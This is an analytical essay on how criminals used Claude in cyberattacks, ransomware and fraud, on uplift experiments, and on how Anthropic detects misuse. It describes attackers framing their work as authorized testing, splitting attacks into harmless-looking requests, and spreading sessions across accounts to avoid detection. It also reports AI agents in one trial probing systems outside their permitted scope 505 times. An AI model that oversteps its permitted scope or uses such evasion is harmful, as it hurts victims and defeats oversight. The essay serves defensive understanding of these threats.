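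The tools GTG-1002 used are a reason to doubt how much of the hacking the AI did. The group relied overwhelmingly on free, standard security tools and wrote little of its own beyond the software that connected them to Claude. Anthropic worries that this makes the method easy for other groups to copy. But those tools already automated a good deal before anyone connected them to a language model. In 2015, one person could scan thousands of internet gateways. The number of systems scanned, often the biggest number in a report, is therefore poor evidence of how much the AI added.

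The gain in speed is more plausible for work that used to require a person to read through material, such as making sense of an unfamiliar network or sorting stolen files. Even then, an attacker who has to check for results the AI made up loses some of the time saved.

According to Anthropic, none of the September 2026 operations depended on an entirely new kind of attack, although two of the attackers found previously unknown flaws. The company argues that what changed was the cost of the labor. That is plausible, but its evidence covers only attackers who had AI. Nobody knows how many organizations the extortionist would have robbed in the same month without Claude, or whether he would have tried at all. Estimating the difference requires an experiment in which similar people attempt the same break-in with and without a model.

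### Experiments with and without AI

The largest such experiment found that access to AI models made surprisingly little difference (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). The researchers ran a randomized trial at the research institute RAND for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted simulated attacks, half of them with access to leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

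On the three complete attacks, the differences between people with and without AI were generally small enough to be due to chance. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technically skilled participants. Much of the benefit to novices came from a model helping them get started. Refusals slowed people down. Half of those with AI had a model decline a request, and two fifths of that group needed at least three follow-ups.

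A trial of this size, with participants divided by skill as well as by access to AI, could easily miss a moderate effect, so a statistically insignificant result does not prove that AI made no difference. But the result is evidence against the idea that any beginner with a 2025 chatbot could carry out an attack from start to finish.

The participants used the models as chatbots, and a follow-up suggests this mattered. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code running two newer models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers wrote simple requests that showed no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

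Between the studies, however, the models had improved and had become able to run commands themselves. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes. The extortionist's case falls between the two studies, because he had an agent but only the models of mid-2025. The studies therefore leave it uncertain how much the AI added to what he could do, but they suggest that someone trying the same thing in 2026 would need less skill than he did.

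The experiment most like his situation had people direct an agent. Yu and colleagues recruited 40 testers and matched them in pairs, mainly by experience. One tester in each pair used Claude Code, running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek instead of Claude, and the other worked without a language model. Each had eight hours to break into the same simulated network. Testers earned points for each weakness they demonstrated, with more for serious ones.

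The testers with AI averaged 66 points, against 27 for those without. They scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. All 40 testers got into the outer, internet-facing part of the network, but 13 of the 20 with AI went on to demonstrate a weakness in the internal network, compared with only 3 of the 20 without.

The researchers also ran the agent with nobody directing it. It scored 76 points, better than the average tester with AI, but never got a foothold on any internal machine. This was a single run, so it may have been unlucky, but the result is consistent with an agent that collects plenty of findings and then gets stuck where a person might have redirected it. The testers using AI intervened 1,131 times in total, or about once every eight or nine minutes each, and nearly half the interventions told the agent what to do next.

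On these numbers, one person with an agent did about as much as two and a half average people working separately. That is perhaps equal to a small team, although a real team could share discoveries and divide up the network, and would benefit from its best member. The highest score in the experiment, 158, came from a tester who had no AI, while the best score with AI was 135.

The agents also did things their users should not have allowed. The testers had permission to attack only certain systems, and those with AI went outside the limits 505 times, against 8 times for those without. Four people accounted for most of the 505, but 15 of the 20 did it at least once. An honest tester could lose a client this way, and a criminal may care if his agent attracts attention by probing systems he never meant to touch. A person who directs an agent may not have decided everything it does.

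### What models can do with nobody helping

AISI measures the length of the tasks a model can complete alone by how long they would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a figure of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. The model would succeed four times out of five on hacking tasks of that length.

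AISI's 16-minute figure is consistent with the espionage campaign, in which Claude worked for hours between approvals, because the conditions differed. AISI required a high success rate and limited how much text the model could process on each task, whereas GTG-1002 could let the model process much more, retry failures and target 30 organizations, expecting many attempts to fail. Its program also split long attacks into short jobs. A model that is reliable for only 16 minutes at a time can contribute to a much longer operation if other software and a few people coordinate the work.

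In November 2025 AISI estimated that the limit on task length had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and two models tested that spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well ahead of even that trend.

AISI also builds whole simulated networks, called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Among seven models released up to February 2026, the best single attempt completed 22 of the 32 steps. Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range in April 2026, and a later version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts.

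This is some of the better independent evidence about the 2025 campaigns. If no model available that summer could complete an attack on a small, undefended network by itself, the people behind the campaigns probably contributed more than a list of targets. The inference isn't certain, because the extortionist looked for weak equipment, and some of the real victims may have been easier to attack than the range. But the evidence supports Anthropic's statement that humans were in the loop, and makes it unlikely that "end-to-end" was literally true.

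The same evidence would no longer rule out a fully autonomous attack. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded with a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The centre wants organizations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

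The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, which a member of the public can't do. A mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9, and no security team was watching the network.

The lack of a security team may matter most. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the earlier of the two models, concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The model passed all of Irregular's simulated network attacks. On tasks that required avoiding detection, it succeeded 52 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy.

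## The other misuse cases in the August 2025 report

The extortion campaign is one of ten cases in Anthropic's August 2025 report. The others range from a nine-month spying operation to a set of accounts that nobody ever typed a request into. Anthropic draws on them to argue that AI lets people with few technical skills commit crimes that used to take years of training. A ransomware seller in the UK is a better example of this than the extortionist, whom Anthropic calls "sophisticated".

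### The ransomware seller

Anthropic uses the label GTG-5004 for someone in the UK who used Claude to develop, market and distribute ransomware. The seller first advertised on the dark web, a set of sites reached through anonymizing software, on 17 January 2025. According to Anthropic, the ransomware cost $400 alone or $800 with a control panel for managing victims. A tool for disguising Windows programs from antivirus software cost $1,200. The seller offered all three products on criminal forums, describing them as "for educational and research use only".

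Security researchers call this business ransomware as a service. One person makes the software, and the customers find victims, break in and collect the ransom. Criminals who couldn't program were buying ransomware this way before language models existed. This case is new because the seller apparently couldn't program the ransomware either.

According to Anthropic, the product encrypted files on a victim's own drives and on shared network folders, deleted the backup copies that Windows makes, and came with a separate tool for unlocking the files of victims who paid. The seller started with basic encryption and kept prompting Claude to add features. Later versions could resist analysis and receive commands remotely. Anthropic believes the seller could not have written the encryption or diagnosed failures without Claude.

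That belief rests on what the seller asked for, and people ask AI models for many things they could do themselves. In another case in the report, a Russian-speaking developer relied heavily on Claude to write malware that took screenshots and posed as Zoom or as a cryptocurrency trading program. Anthropic says this developer knew the inner workings of Windows well, so heavy use of Claude doesn't show that someone lacks skill. Anthropic may have had better evidence about GTG-5004, such as failed attempts to fix a fault alone, but it published no conversations from that case, real or simulated.

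The Russian-speaking developer's malware may have reached victims quickly. Within two hours of Claude generating the code, copies appeared on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for checking. Malware authors sometimes upload their own work to see whether antivirus programs catch it, but these copies came from Russia, the UK and Ukraine, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the malware was possibly in use.

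Anthropic banned GTG-5004's account after the ransomware had gone on sale. It has not given the date of the ban, the number of buyers or the names of any victims. Buyers don't need Claude to run the software, so the ban didn't affect copies already sold. The ban may have left the seller unable to repair or update the ransomware, at least until they found another model.

### The North Korean remote workers

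The North Korean workers mostly used Claude for ordinary office work. They held remote programming jobs at foreign technology companies under false identities to earn money for North Korea's government, which is under international sanctions. Anthropic cites FBI assessments that such schemes bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year for the country's weapons programs.

The workers used Claude to invent career histories, tailor résumés to job advertisements, prepare for interviews and get answers during coding tests. Once hired, they used it to write code and messages to colleagues. By Anthropic's count, 61 percent of the activity was frontend development (building the part of a website or app that users see), 26 percent was general programming and scripting, 10 percent was interview preparation, and 3 percent was backend development (building the part that runs on servers). About 80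 percent of the activity was consistent with already having a job. Programming made up 90 percent, so some of it was presumably for job applications, such as hiring tests and sample projects.

Anthropic describes these workers as completely dependent on AI. North Korea used to train its IT workers for years at institutions such as Kim Il Sung University, which limited how many it could deploy. Anthropic wrote that AI had "eliminated this constraint". Some of the simulated requests it published do suggest that the workers lacked basic workplace and cultural knowledge. In one, a worker asks how to use Outlook, and in another, a worker asks what somebody meant by mentioning the season's first picnic. These requests are stronger evidence of dependence than asking Claude to write a settings page, which a competent programmer might do to save time.

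Even so, the workers may have relied on each other as well as on Claude. In *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations*, McKenzie (2026) describes being invited into one North Korean cell's online workspaces and following a new recruit, Jasmine, through her first three weeks. Jasmine had no technical skills and had never been to a job interview, yet within days the cell booked her to meet a client's chief executive. The cell had recruited her as a "caller", someone with good spoken English who attends interviews and meetings, while other operatives did the technical work. Some of the people who asked Claude very basic questions may have had colleagues who could program. Anthropic also sees only the workers who use Claude, and skilled programmers have less reason to use it.

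Anthropic banned the accounts after the workers had found jobs. A ban doesn't end their employment, and they can try another AI model if they lose access to one.

The wider scheme continued in 2026, although no public evidence ties the people in later cases to the accounts that Anthropic banned. In April, the US Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* described an operation that used at least 80 stolen identities to get work at more than 100 US companies and brought in over $5 million. The two people sentenced had run "laptop farms", places in the US where an accomplice keeps employers' laptops switched on so that a worker abroad appears to be in the country. In June, *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Nisos had infiltrated another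 cell, which used AI in interviews.

By September North Korean applicants were also seeking jobs in healthcare, sales and marketing, according to Huntress, a security company whose findings appear in TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes*. Jobs like these require less code and probably more English, so AI may be helping the workers with language and false identities as much as with programming. *US announces sweeping crackdown on North Koreans working for American IT firms* (Reddy, 2026) reports that in October US prosecutors charged 14 people with helping such workers get hired, and the authorities seized 187 devices.

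### The campaign against Vietnam

A Chinese attacker or group used Claude for nine months in operations against Vietnamese critical infrastructure. Anthropic doesn't say how many people were involved. It based the attribution on their methods, use of Chinese, and choice of targets that suited China's interests in the region.

Anthropic reports that the attacker used Claude for 12 of the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that security teams use to describe attacks in shared terms. A tactic is something the attacker wants to achieve, such as gathering information about a target, getting in, stealing passwords, moving to other machines, taking data or doing damage. Under each tactic, the catalogue lists techniques for achieving it.

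The figure of 12 out of 14 tactics measures only how broadly the attacker used Claude. A tactic presumably counts even if Claude only corrected one script, just as it would if Claude had planned a whole stage of the attack. Guru and colleagues mapped 832 banned accounts onto the same catalogue and found only a weak correlation between the number of techniques an account used and the risk it posed (0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). GTG-1002, the group behind the espionage campaign, got the highest possible risk score with 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about the same spread as dozens of medium-risk accounts.

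In the Vietnam campaign, Claude wrote tools for scanning Vietnamese internet addresses and attacking websites, helped with password cracking, and analyzed the scan results. Anthropic says Claude acted as an adviser, programmer and analyst. The attacker was already an expert in Windows, Linux, web applications and databases, so Claude probably helped more by saving time than by supplying missing knowledge.

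Anthropic's full report says the attacker "appears to have compromised" major Vietnamese telecommunications providers, government databases and systems for managing agriculture, while its announcement mentions only "an attempt to compromise" telecommunications infrastructure. The announcement may just be loosely worded, but whether the attack succeeded matters to people who use those networks.

It is also unclear when the attacker lost access. Anthropic says it added monitoring and shared intelligence with the authorities, but doesn't mention a ban. It probably closed the accounts at some point, because this use plainly broke its rules.

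### Four accounts that never sent a request

On 22 October 2024 a North Korean group opened four Claude accounts. Anthropic's automated system banned two of them immediately, and the group abandoned the other two. The group sent no prompts from any of the four. It had connected through internet addresses and domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had already reported, which is probably how the system detected it.

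This group runs a campaign called Contagious Interview. Its members pose as recruiters, offer a programmer a job, and set a coding test that infects the programmer's computer. The group never asked Claude for anything, but Anthropic suspects, based on the group's record, that it wanted help improving its malware and writing convincing tests and messages.

The news article *Crims laud Claude, use Anthropic's AI to plant ransomware* pointed out that this is the only successful prevention in Anthropic's report. Claude had already given some help in all the other cases, and Anthropic deserves credit for stopping this one before it gave any.

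Anthropic prevented the group from using Claude, but the group carried on without it. When the report came out, outside researchers had counted more than 140 victims. By September 2026 the group had compromised at least 30,000 devices in more than 100 countries and stolen at least $10.71 million in cryptocurrency, according to a joint advisory by Japanese, US, Australian and German agencies, which The Hacker News' *Contagious Interview Campaign Compromises 30,000 Devices, Steals $10.71M in Crypto* (2026) summarizes. These figures don't show how fast the campaign grew, because the earlier one is for victims and the later one is for devices. No one knows how much more the group would have stolen with Claude, or whether it got similar help from another model.

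The advisory also connects the two North Korean cases. The agencies suspect that the group and some of the remote workers belong to the same government department, and they found that some people do both kinds of work. If the suspicion is correct, Anthropic turned away part of an organization whose other members may have used Claude to keep their remote jobs.

### Four kinds of fraud

Anthropic describes the fraud cases more briefly:

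- **Profiles of victims:** A member of a Russian-speaking forum had Claude analyze stealer logs, the files that password-stealing malware collects from infected computers. Claude sorted the websites each victim visited and built a profile of the person's habits.
- **Stolen credit cards:** A Spanish-speaking criminal used Claude Code to maintain and improve an invitation-only shop that checks stolen cards and resells them.
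- **Romance scams:** A bot on the messaging app Telegram, with more than 10,000 monthly users, wrote messages for scammers to send to their targets. It offered several AI models and advertised Claude as the emotionally intelligent one.
- **Synthetic identities:** Someone used Claude to help build a service that supplies false identities. Under this heading Anthropic printed its description of the card shop a second time, evidently by mistake, so it has made almost nothing else public about the case.

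In September 2026 Anthropic described a "cousin" of the romance scam bot case, a much larger operation run by a different operator, the Chinese app studio GTG-15001. The studio built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with invented people. Scammers using the Telegram bot had asked for messages to use themselves, but in the studio's apps Claude held the conversations itself, as more than 4,700 characters. Over two weeks in April 2026 it sent roughly 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of up to 94 each. The studio hired real people for the things Claude couldn't do, such as live video calls.

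### Whether AI lowers the skill needed for crime

The table sets the ten cases side by side. The skill column follows Anthropic's own descriptions.

| Case | Attacker's skill | What Claude did | When access ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion campaign (GTG-2002) | Sophisticated | Worked on every phase, including inside networks | After the thefts |
| Ransomware seller (GTG-5004) | Basic coding only | Wrote the ransomware | After it went on sale |
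| North Korean workers | Unable to code or write professionally alone | Wrote code, messages and interview answers | After they had jobs |
| Vietnam campaign | Expert in several systems | Wrote tools and gave advice | No ban reported; the campaign lasted nine months |
| Contagious Interview accounts | Sophisticated | Nothing | Before the first request |
| Russian-speaking developer | Strong knowledge of Windows | Wrote malware | No ban reported; copies already in circulation |
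| Profiles of victims | Advanced in data processing | Analyzed stolen data | No ban reported |
| Card shop | Sophisticated | Maintained and improved the software | No ban reported; the shop was running |
| Romance scam bot | Not described | Wrote messages | No ban reported; the bot had over 10,000 monthly users |
| Synthetic identities | Not described | Helped build the service | No ban reported; the service was running |

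Only the ransomware seller and the North Korean workers clearly support Anthropic's claim. The romance scam bot supports a version of it, because the bot let scammers write persuasively in languages they didn't speak well. In six of the ten cases, Anthropic credits the attacker with considerable skill, and one of those attackers never used Claude. The other five presumably worked faster with Claude, but they were not beginners doing an expert's job.

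Some of those five may have been less skilled than they looked. Anthropic calls the card shop's owner sophisticated, apparently because of features Claude Code helped build.

Ten hand-picked cases can't show how common unskilled attackers are. Guru and colleagues studied a larger sample and found that an attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score, accounting for about 8 percent of its variation. This is roughly what one would expect if AI made up for missing skill. But Claude graded the attackers' skill from their prompts and use of tools. The score also partly measures potential harm, so a high score doesn't mean that an attack succeeded. And the sample contains no attackers who worked without AI.

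Anthropic made the claim more strongly in September 2026, under the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Much of its evidence there concerns how few people an operation now needs, rather than how little those people need to know. The French-speaking activist who got into at least 14 organizations worked alone, but also built a custom scanner and exploited a previously undocumented flaw. Claude helped with the exploit, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of the rest the activist could have done without it.

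The 2025 cases support the more limited claim that someone who can barely program can use AI to produce working malware or pass as a programmer. Neither the ransomware seller nor the remote workers are known to have broken into a company's network. The attackers in the extortion and Vietnam campaigns did break in, but Anthropic considered them skilled.

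## How Anthropic finds misuse

Anthropic has said little about how it discovered the extortion campaign. The best clue is in its account of the Vietnam campaign, where it writes that it identified the attacker through "ad hoc threat hunting", "like with the first case", which in the August 2025 report is the extortion campaign. Threat hunting means that investigators search for misuse without waiting for an automated alert, and "ad hoc" suggests that they weren't following a fixed routine. So a person probably found the extortionist, and Anthropic's automated screening either missed the campaign or raised alerts that nobody acted on in time.

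What Anthropic did next fits this reading. It began developing a classifier tailored to this type of activity, and it added another detection method so that its "standard safety enforcement pipeline" would capture similar behavior. It would hardly have needed either if the pipeline had caught the extortionist. (In the announcement, Anthropic describes the classifier as already developed. In the full report, published the same day, it had only begun the work.)

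Anthropic also wrote that it banned the accounts "as soon as we discovered this operation", but by then the attacker had targeted at least 17 organizations.

Anthropic found some of the other cases in different ways. An automated check caught two of the four North Korean accounts at sign-up, and the group then abandoned the others. Public reporting, followed by information from partners, led Anthropic to the remote workers. An analysis tool called Clio turned up the Russian-speaking malware developer, and an independent researcher pointed Anthropic to the romance scam bot. Anthropic doesn't say how it found the remaining four. It credits none of the ten cases to a classifier scanning conversations, but the report covers cases that needed a deep investigation. When a classifier catches someone in the ordinary way, Anthropic bans them without writing up the case.

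### Checks at sign-up

Anthropic can first stop an attacker when he opens an account. The account has no conversations yet, so Anthropic can only check details such as the internet address it connects from. If those match details already linked to an attacker, Anthropic can ban the account before it sends a request.

The sign-up check fails against anyone with no known history, which may be how the extortionist got an account. It also fails when an attacker uses an honest customer's account. In September 2026 Anthropic described how suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole API keys, the secret codes that let software use an AI model and charge the use to the key's owner. The attackers used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. The key's owner had presumably signed up in good faith, so a sign-up check would not have prevented this.

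### Classifiers

Once an account is in use, classifiers screen both the user's messages and Claude's responses, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Each classifier is a Claude model that the company has either given special instructions or trained further to detect one kind of violation, and several can run at once during a conversation. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes much the same arrangement.

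A classifier turns each piece of conversation into a label or a score. Anthropic can use the result to warn the user, close the account, or change or block Claude's answer before the user sees it. The classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so they must be cheap to run. They also mustn't interfere too often with people who are doing nothing wrong.

Anthropic has published one fairly detailed look at its classifiers' mistakes. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, had a Claude model rate a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. They grouped the conversations by topic and compared each group's ratings with how often the classifiers had flagged its conversations. The two measures broadly agreed (correlation 0.71), but the classifiers wrongly flagged advice on résumés, the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons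 creatures, and programming questions that touched on security or networking. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31 percent of the conversations in a group about "unconstrained fictional roleplay".

These results are two years old, and the researchers used one Claude model's judgments as the correct answers, so any error it shared with the classifiers would have gone undetected. The mistake about security questions still matters because intruders and honest security workers ask for many of the same things, so a classifier strict enough to stop the intruders will also flag many honest workers.

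### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something very rare. In an invented example, people hold 10 million sessions with an AI agent, of which 100 are malicious. A classifier catches 90 percent of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious sessions | 90 | 10 |
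| 9,999,900 honest sessions | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 |

The classifier has flagged about 10,090 sessions, and 90 of them, under 1 percent, are malicious. At five minutes per session, a reviewer would need about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks, to check them all. Banning every flagged user automatically would avoid that work, but it would also ban the users behind roughly 110 honest sessions for each malicious session caught.

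Catching more of the attacks would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. Even if the classifier caught all 100, that share would still be about 1 percent. Lowering the false alarm rate would help far more. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one legitimate session in 110,000, instead of one in 1,000.

Anthropic doesn't publish its error rates, so outsiders can't tell how closely this arithmetic matches its situation. But it suggests one way a classifier and a human hunt could both have played a part in the extortion case. The classifier might have flagged some of the sessions, and those flags might have sat among thousands of others until an investigator found the campaign by another route.

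### When each request looks harmless

Many of the extortionist's requests would have looked ordinary one at a time. Claude scanned a network, listed the most important servers, sorted records and worked out from financial files how much money an organization had. An administrator might ask for the first two, and an accountant for the others. The attacker's standing instructions also presented the work as authorized security testing. The requests amounted to an attack because the user combined them and repeated them against one organization after another, with no connection to any of them.

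A note that threatens to publish patient records unless the reader pays in Bitcoin looks criminal on its own, and Claude wrote such notes for the campaign. Anthropic hasn't explained why no automated alert on those notes ended the campaign sooner.

Looking at whole accounts can also solve much of the false alarm problem. Suppose, in the invented example, that two criminals ran 50 malicious sessions each and about a million honest people ran ten sessions each. The classifier would flag each criminal about 45 times. If false alarms fall at random, an honest person has about a one in eight million chance of getting three or more. An investigator who looked only at accounts with at least three flags would find both criminals and probably nobody else.

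In practice, false alarms aren't spread randomly across accounts. A professional security tester may set off the same classifier every day and end up on the investigator's list with the criminals. The method would also fail if the criminals spread the same 100 sessions over 100 accounts, because no account would have more than one flag. Detection therefore has to connect accounts as well as sessions.

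### Summaries of summaries

Anthropic built a tool to detect misuse at the account level after releasing a feature in October 2024 that lets Claude operate a computer desktop. A request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site, or from someone running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, explains how the company tells the two apart.

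A Claude model first reads each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots, and condenses it to a few hundred tokens. The summary records what the user seems to want, what happened as a result, and details such as the language. Hundreds of these summaries fit in the model's context window, so in a second pass it reads them together, usually for one user at a time, and writes a report that describes the overall pattern, lists possible harms, and cites typical interactions. It also assigns a level of harm, which Anthropic uses to decide which reports a person should look at.

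A reviewer first reads the model's report. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer reads the interactions it cites and a random sample of others to check that the model has described the user's activity correctly. Anthropic also tells the model to flag obviously harmful use that isn't on its list. In one case, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list hadn't covered.

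When Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals, they judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether the interaction was harmful, and 98 percent complete enough. The researchers found the reports on whole accounts reliable in practice, but that reliability is harder to measure because the reports contain broader inferences. A cover story may do the most damage to those inferences. For example, if an attacker says throughout that he is a hired tester, a summary of his goals may repeat the claim.

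In February 2025 Sumers and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was extending the method to hacking. On 12 August, two weeks before it announced the extortion case, Anthropic listed "potential harmful cyber use" among the things it monitored this way. So a tool designed to spot harm across many requests existed at about the time of the campaign, yet Anthropic credits a manual search with the discovery. Perhaps the tool didn't yet cover Claude Code, or perhaps it did and its reports on the attacker were waiting for a reviewer.

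### Clio

Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", compares conversations across many users. Tamkin and colleagues describe four main steps:

1. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
2. Clio converts the descriptions into lists of numbers that place similar meanings close together, and sorts them into groups.
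3. A model gives each group a title and a summary.
4. Clio arranges the groups into broader categories that an analyst can browse on a map.

Clio's main advantage over a classifier is that an analyst doesn't need to know in advance what to look for. The researchers estimated that running it on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio put 94 percent in the right category, compared with 5 percent for guessing.

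When Clio is used for research, it discards groups that come from too few accounts, and a model removes any summary that contains private information. Anthropic's safety staff use a version without those two protections and can trace its results to individual accounts, so when they see a suspicious pattern, they can identify whom to ban.

With this version of Clio, Anthropic found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts turned out to be automated and working together, and Anthropic removed them. Clio can catch this kind of coordination even when the wording differs, because it groups conversations by meaning.

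One person attacking 17 organizations is much harder for Clio to detect. Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio isn't useful for rare behavior, "such as a single example of extreme misuse". The extortionist's sessions might have been grouped with ordinary security work under a title like "network testing", with no sign of the extortion. The limit isn't absolute, because the malware developer Anthropic found through Clio was apparently one person too. His requests may have been more alike, since he kept returning to the same malicious program.

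Anthropic doesn't ban anyone automatically on the strength of a Clio group. People from a small authorized team review the conversations first.

By 2026 the company had renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. It let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, use the tool to run their own studies on conversations from April and May (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers saw only categories and percentages, not the conversations themselves. Some categories showed people breaking Anthropic's rules. Anthropic passes such findings to its Safeguards team, so a study of how people work with Claude can also produce a lead on misuse.

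### Information from outside

Anthropic also compares activity on its service with indicators of compromise, which are traces that can identify an attacker, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints. It gets these indicators from security companies, governments and public reports. A match gives investigators accounts to examine, which may lead them to others.

Matching known indicators with activity worked well against the North Korean remote workers, where Anthropic started from published reports and found a large number of accounts. Anthropic later improved its tools for storing and matching indicators. The method only works if somebody else has already seen the attacker. An attacker can also change addresses, and an address that many people share may point to the wrong person.

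Tips can reveal an attacker who has left no such trace. Users can report problems to Anthropic, and its staff watch social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums. People who sell something are easiest to find this way, because they have to advertise. The ransomware seller posted on criminal forums, and the romance scam bot had thousands of users. The extortionist had no customers to attract, and his victims had little reason to contact Anthropic, because a ransom note doesn't show which AI model helped write it.

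### The investigators

Human investigators at Anthropic follow up leads from all these sources. According to the company's *Threat Intelligence*, they review the activity to work out what the user was doing and how, try to establish who is behind it, ban the accounts, and use what they learn to improve classifiers and rules. They may also share their findings with governments and other companies.

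Investigators can also begin without a lead, as they seem to have done in the extortion case. For example, Anthropic describes comparing an account's activity with typical use and looking into unusual jumps. A person can notice that a burst of scanning, a set of hospital records and a letter demanding money are connected, even if no one has trained a model to recognize that combination. But investigators can look at only a tiny part of the traffic, and when they find one attacker, they still can't tell how many similar ones they missed.

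Anthropic noted in September 2026 that investigators can no longer infer much from an attack's quality about who is responsible, because AI can supply the expertise. A lone criminal with an AI agent can leave the kind of traces that once suggested a government.

When Anthropic discovers an attack, it can build a classifier that makes similar attacks easier to catch. It did this after both the extortion campaign and the espionage campaign, and after the latter it also began work on tools for earlier detection, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*. The first attack of each kind still has to be found by other means, and the August 2025 extortion campaign had at least 17 targets by the time it was found.

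### Keeping the records

Connecting sessions requires a record of the earlier ones. Some business customers had an arrangement called zero data retention, under which Anthropic analyzed their requests and then discarded them, so investigators couldn't search those requests later.

Anthropic ended zero retention for its most capable models on 9 June 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period for requests and answers, and gives data extortion campaigns as an example of misuse that becomes visible only across many requests. The rule was new only for organizations that had zero retention. Anthropic already kept the conversations of people on its consumer plans, including those who used Claude Code.

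The rule also applies only to what Anthropic calls Mythos-class models. The cyberattacks in its September 2026 report all involved less capable Claude models, so the change was mainly a precaution against future attacks.

Many businesses objected, especially those in regulated industries. Their complaints led Anthropic to back away from the requirement, Willing (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The month before, OpenAI had announced a system for monitoring safety without keeping customers' requests. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes Anthropic's own compromise. The customer stores the records in its own cloud account, and Anthropic's automated systems scan a moving window of them for serious misuse and stolen credentials. Any alert goes to the customer, so no one at Anthropic has to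 read anything.

This should work reasonably well for a bank whose API key has been stolen, because the bank knows its own staff and wants the thief out. But the customer has to do the checking. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the queue of alerts "is now yours to staff". Anthropic also gave eligible customers zero retention on two of the covered models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, until the new system was ready. This kept customers who would otherwise have stayed away, but Anthropic has been less able to connect their sessions during that time.

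### The privacy objection

People tell Claude about their illnesses, legal troubles and employers' secrets, and nearly all of these people have nothing to do with crime. To find a few attackers, Anthropic also stores and analyzes everyone else's conversations. Someone may reasonably object to that even if no human reads the conversations, because they can leak, and a company or government could later use them for another purpose.

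Anthropic replies that it limits who can read conversations and how long it keeps them. Under the rules for its most capable models, its staff can't read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in certain circumstances, such as when an automated system has flagged a conversation. Each review is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless an automated system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

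Under the exception for flagged conversations, Anthropic may keep a chat that its systems have flagged as a violation for up to two years, and the chat's classifier scores for up to seven. If most flags are false, as in the invented example, most of the people this affects have done nothing wrong. Anthropic could reduce the problem by deleting a conversation as soon as a reviewer clears it, but this wouldn't help people whose conversations are never reviewed.

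Anthropic tells users on its help page that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations and never analyzes a specific individual's behavior, but this describes only the research version. The safety version is meant partly to identify individuals, and it protects privacy by limiting who may use it. Tamkin and colleagues say so openly, but a user who reads only the help page could easily think the assurances cover both versions.

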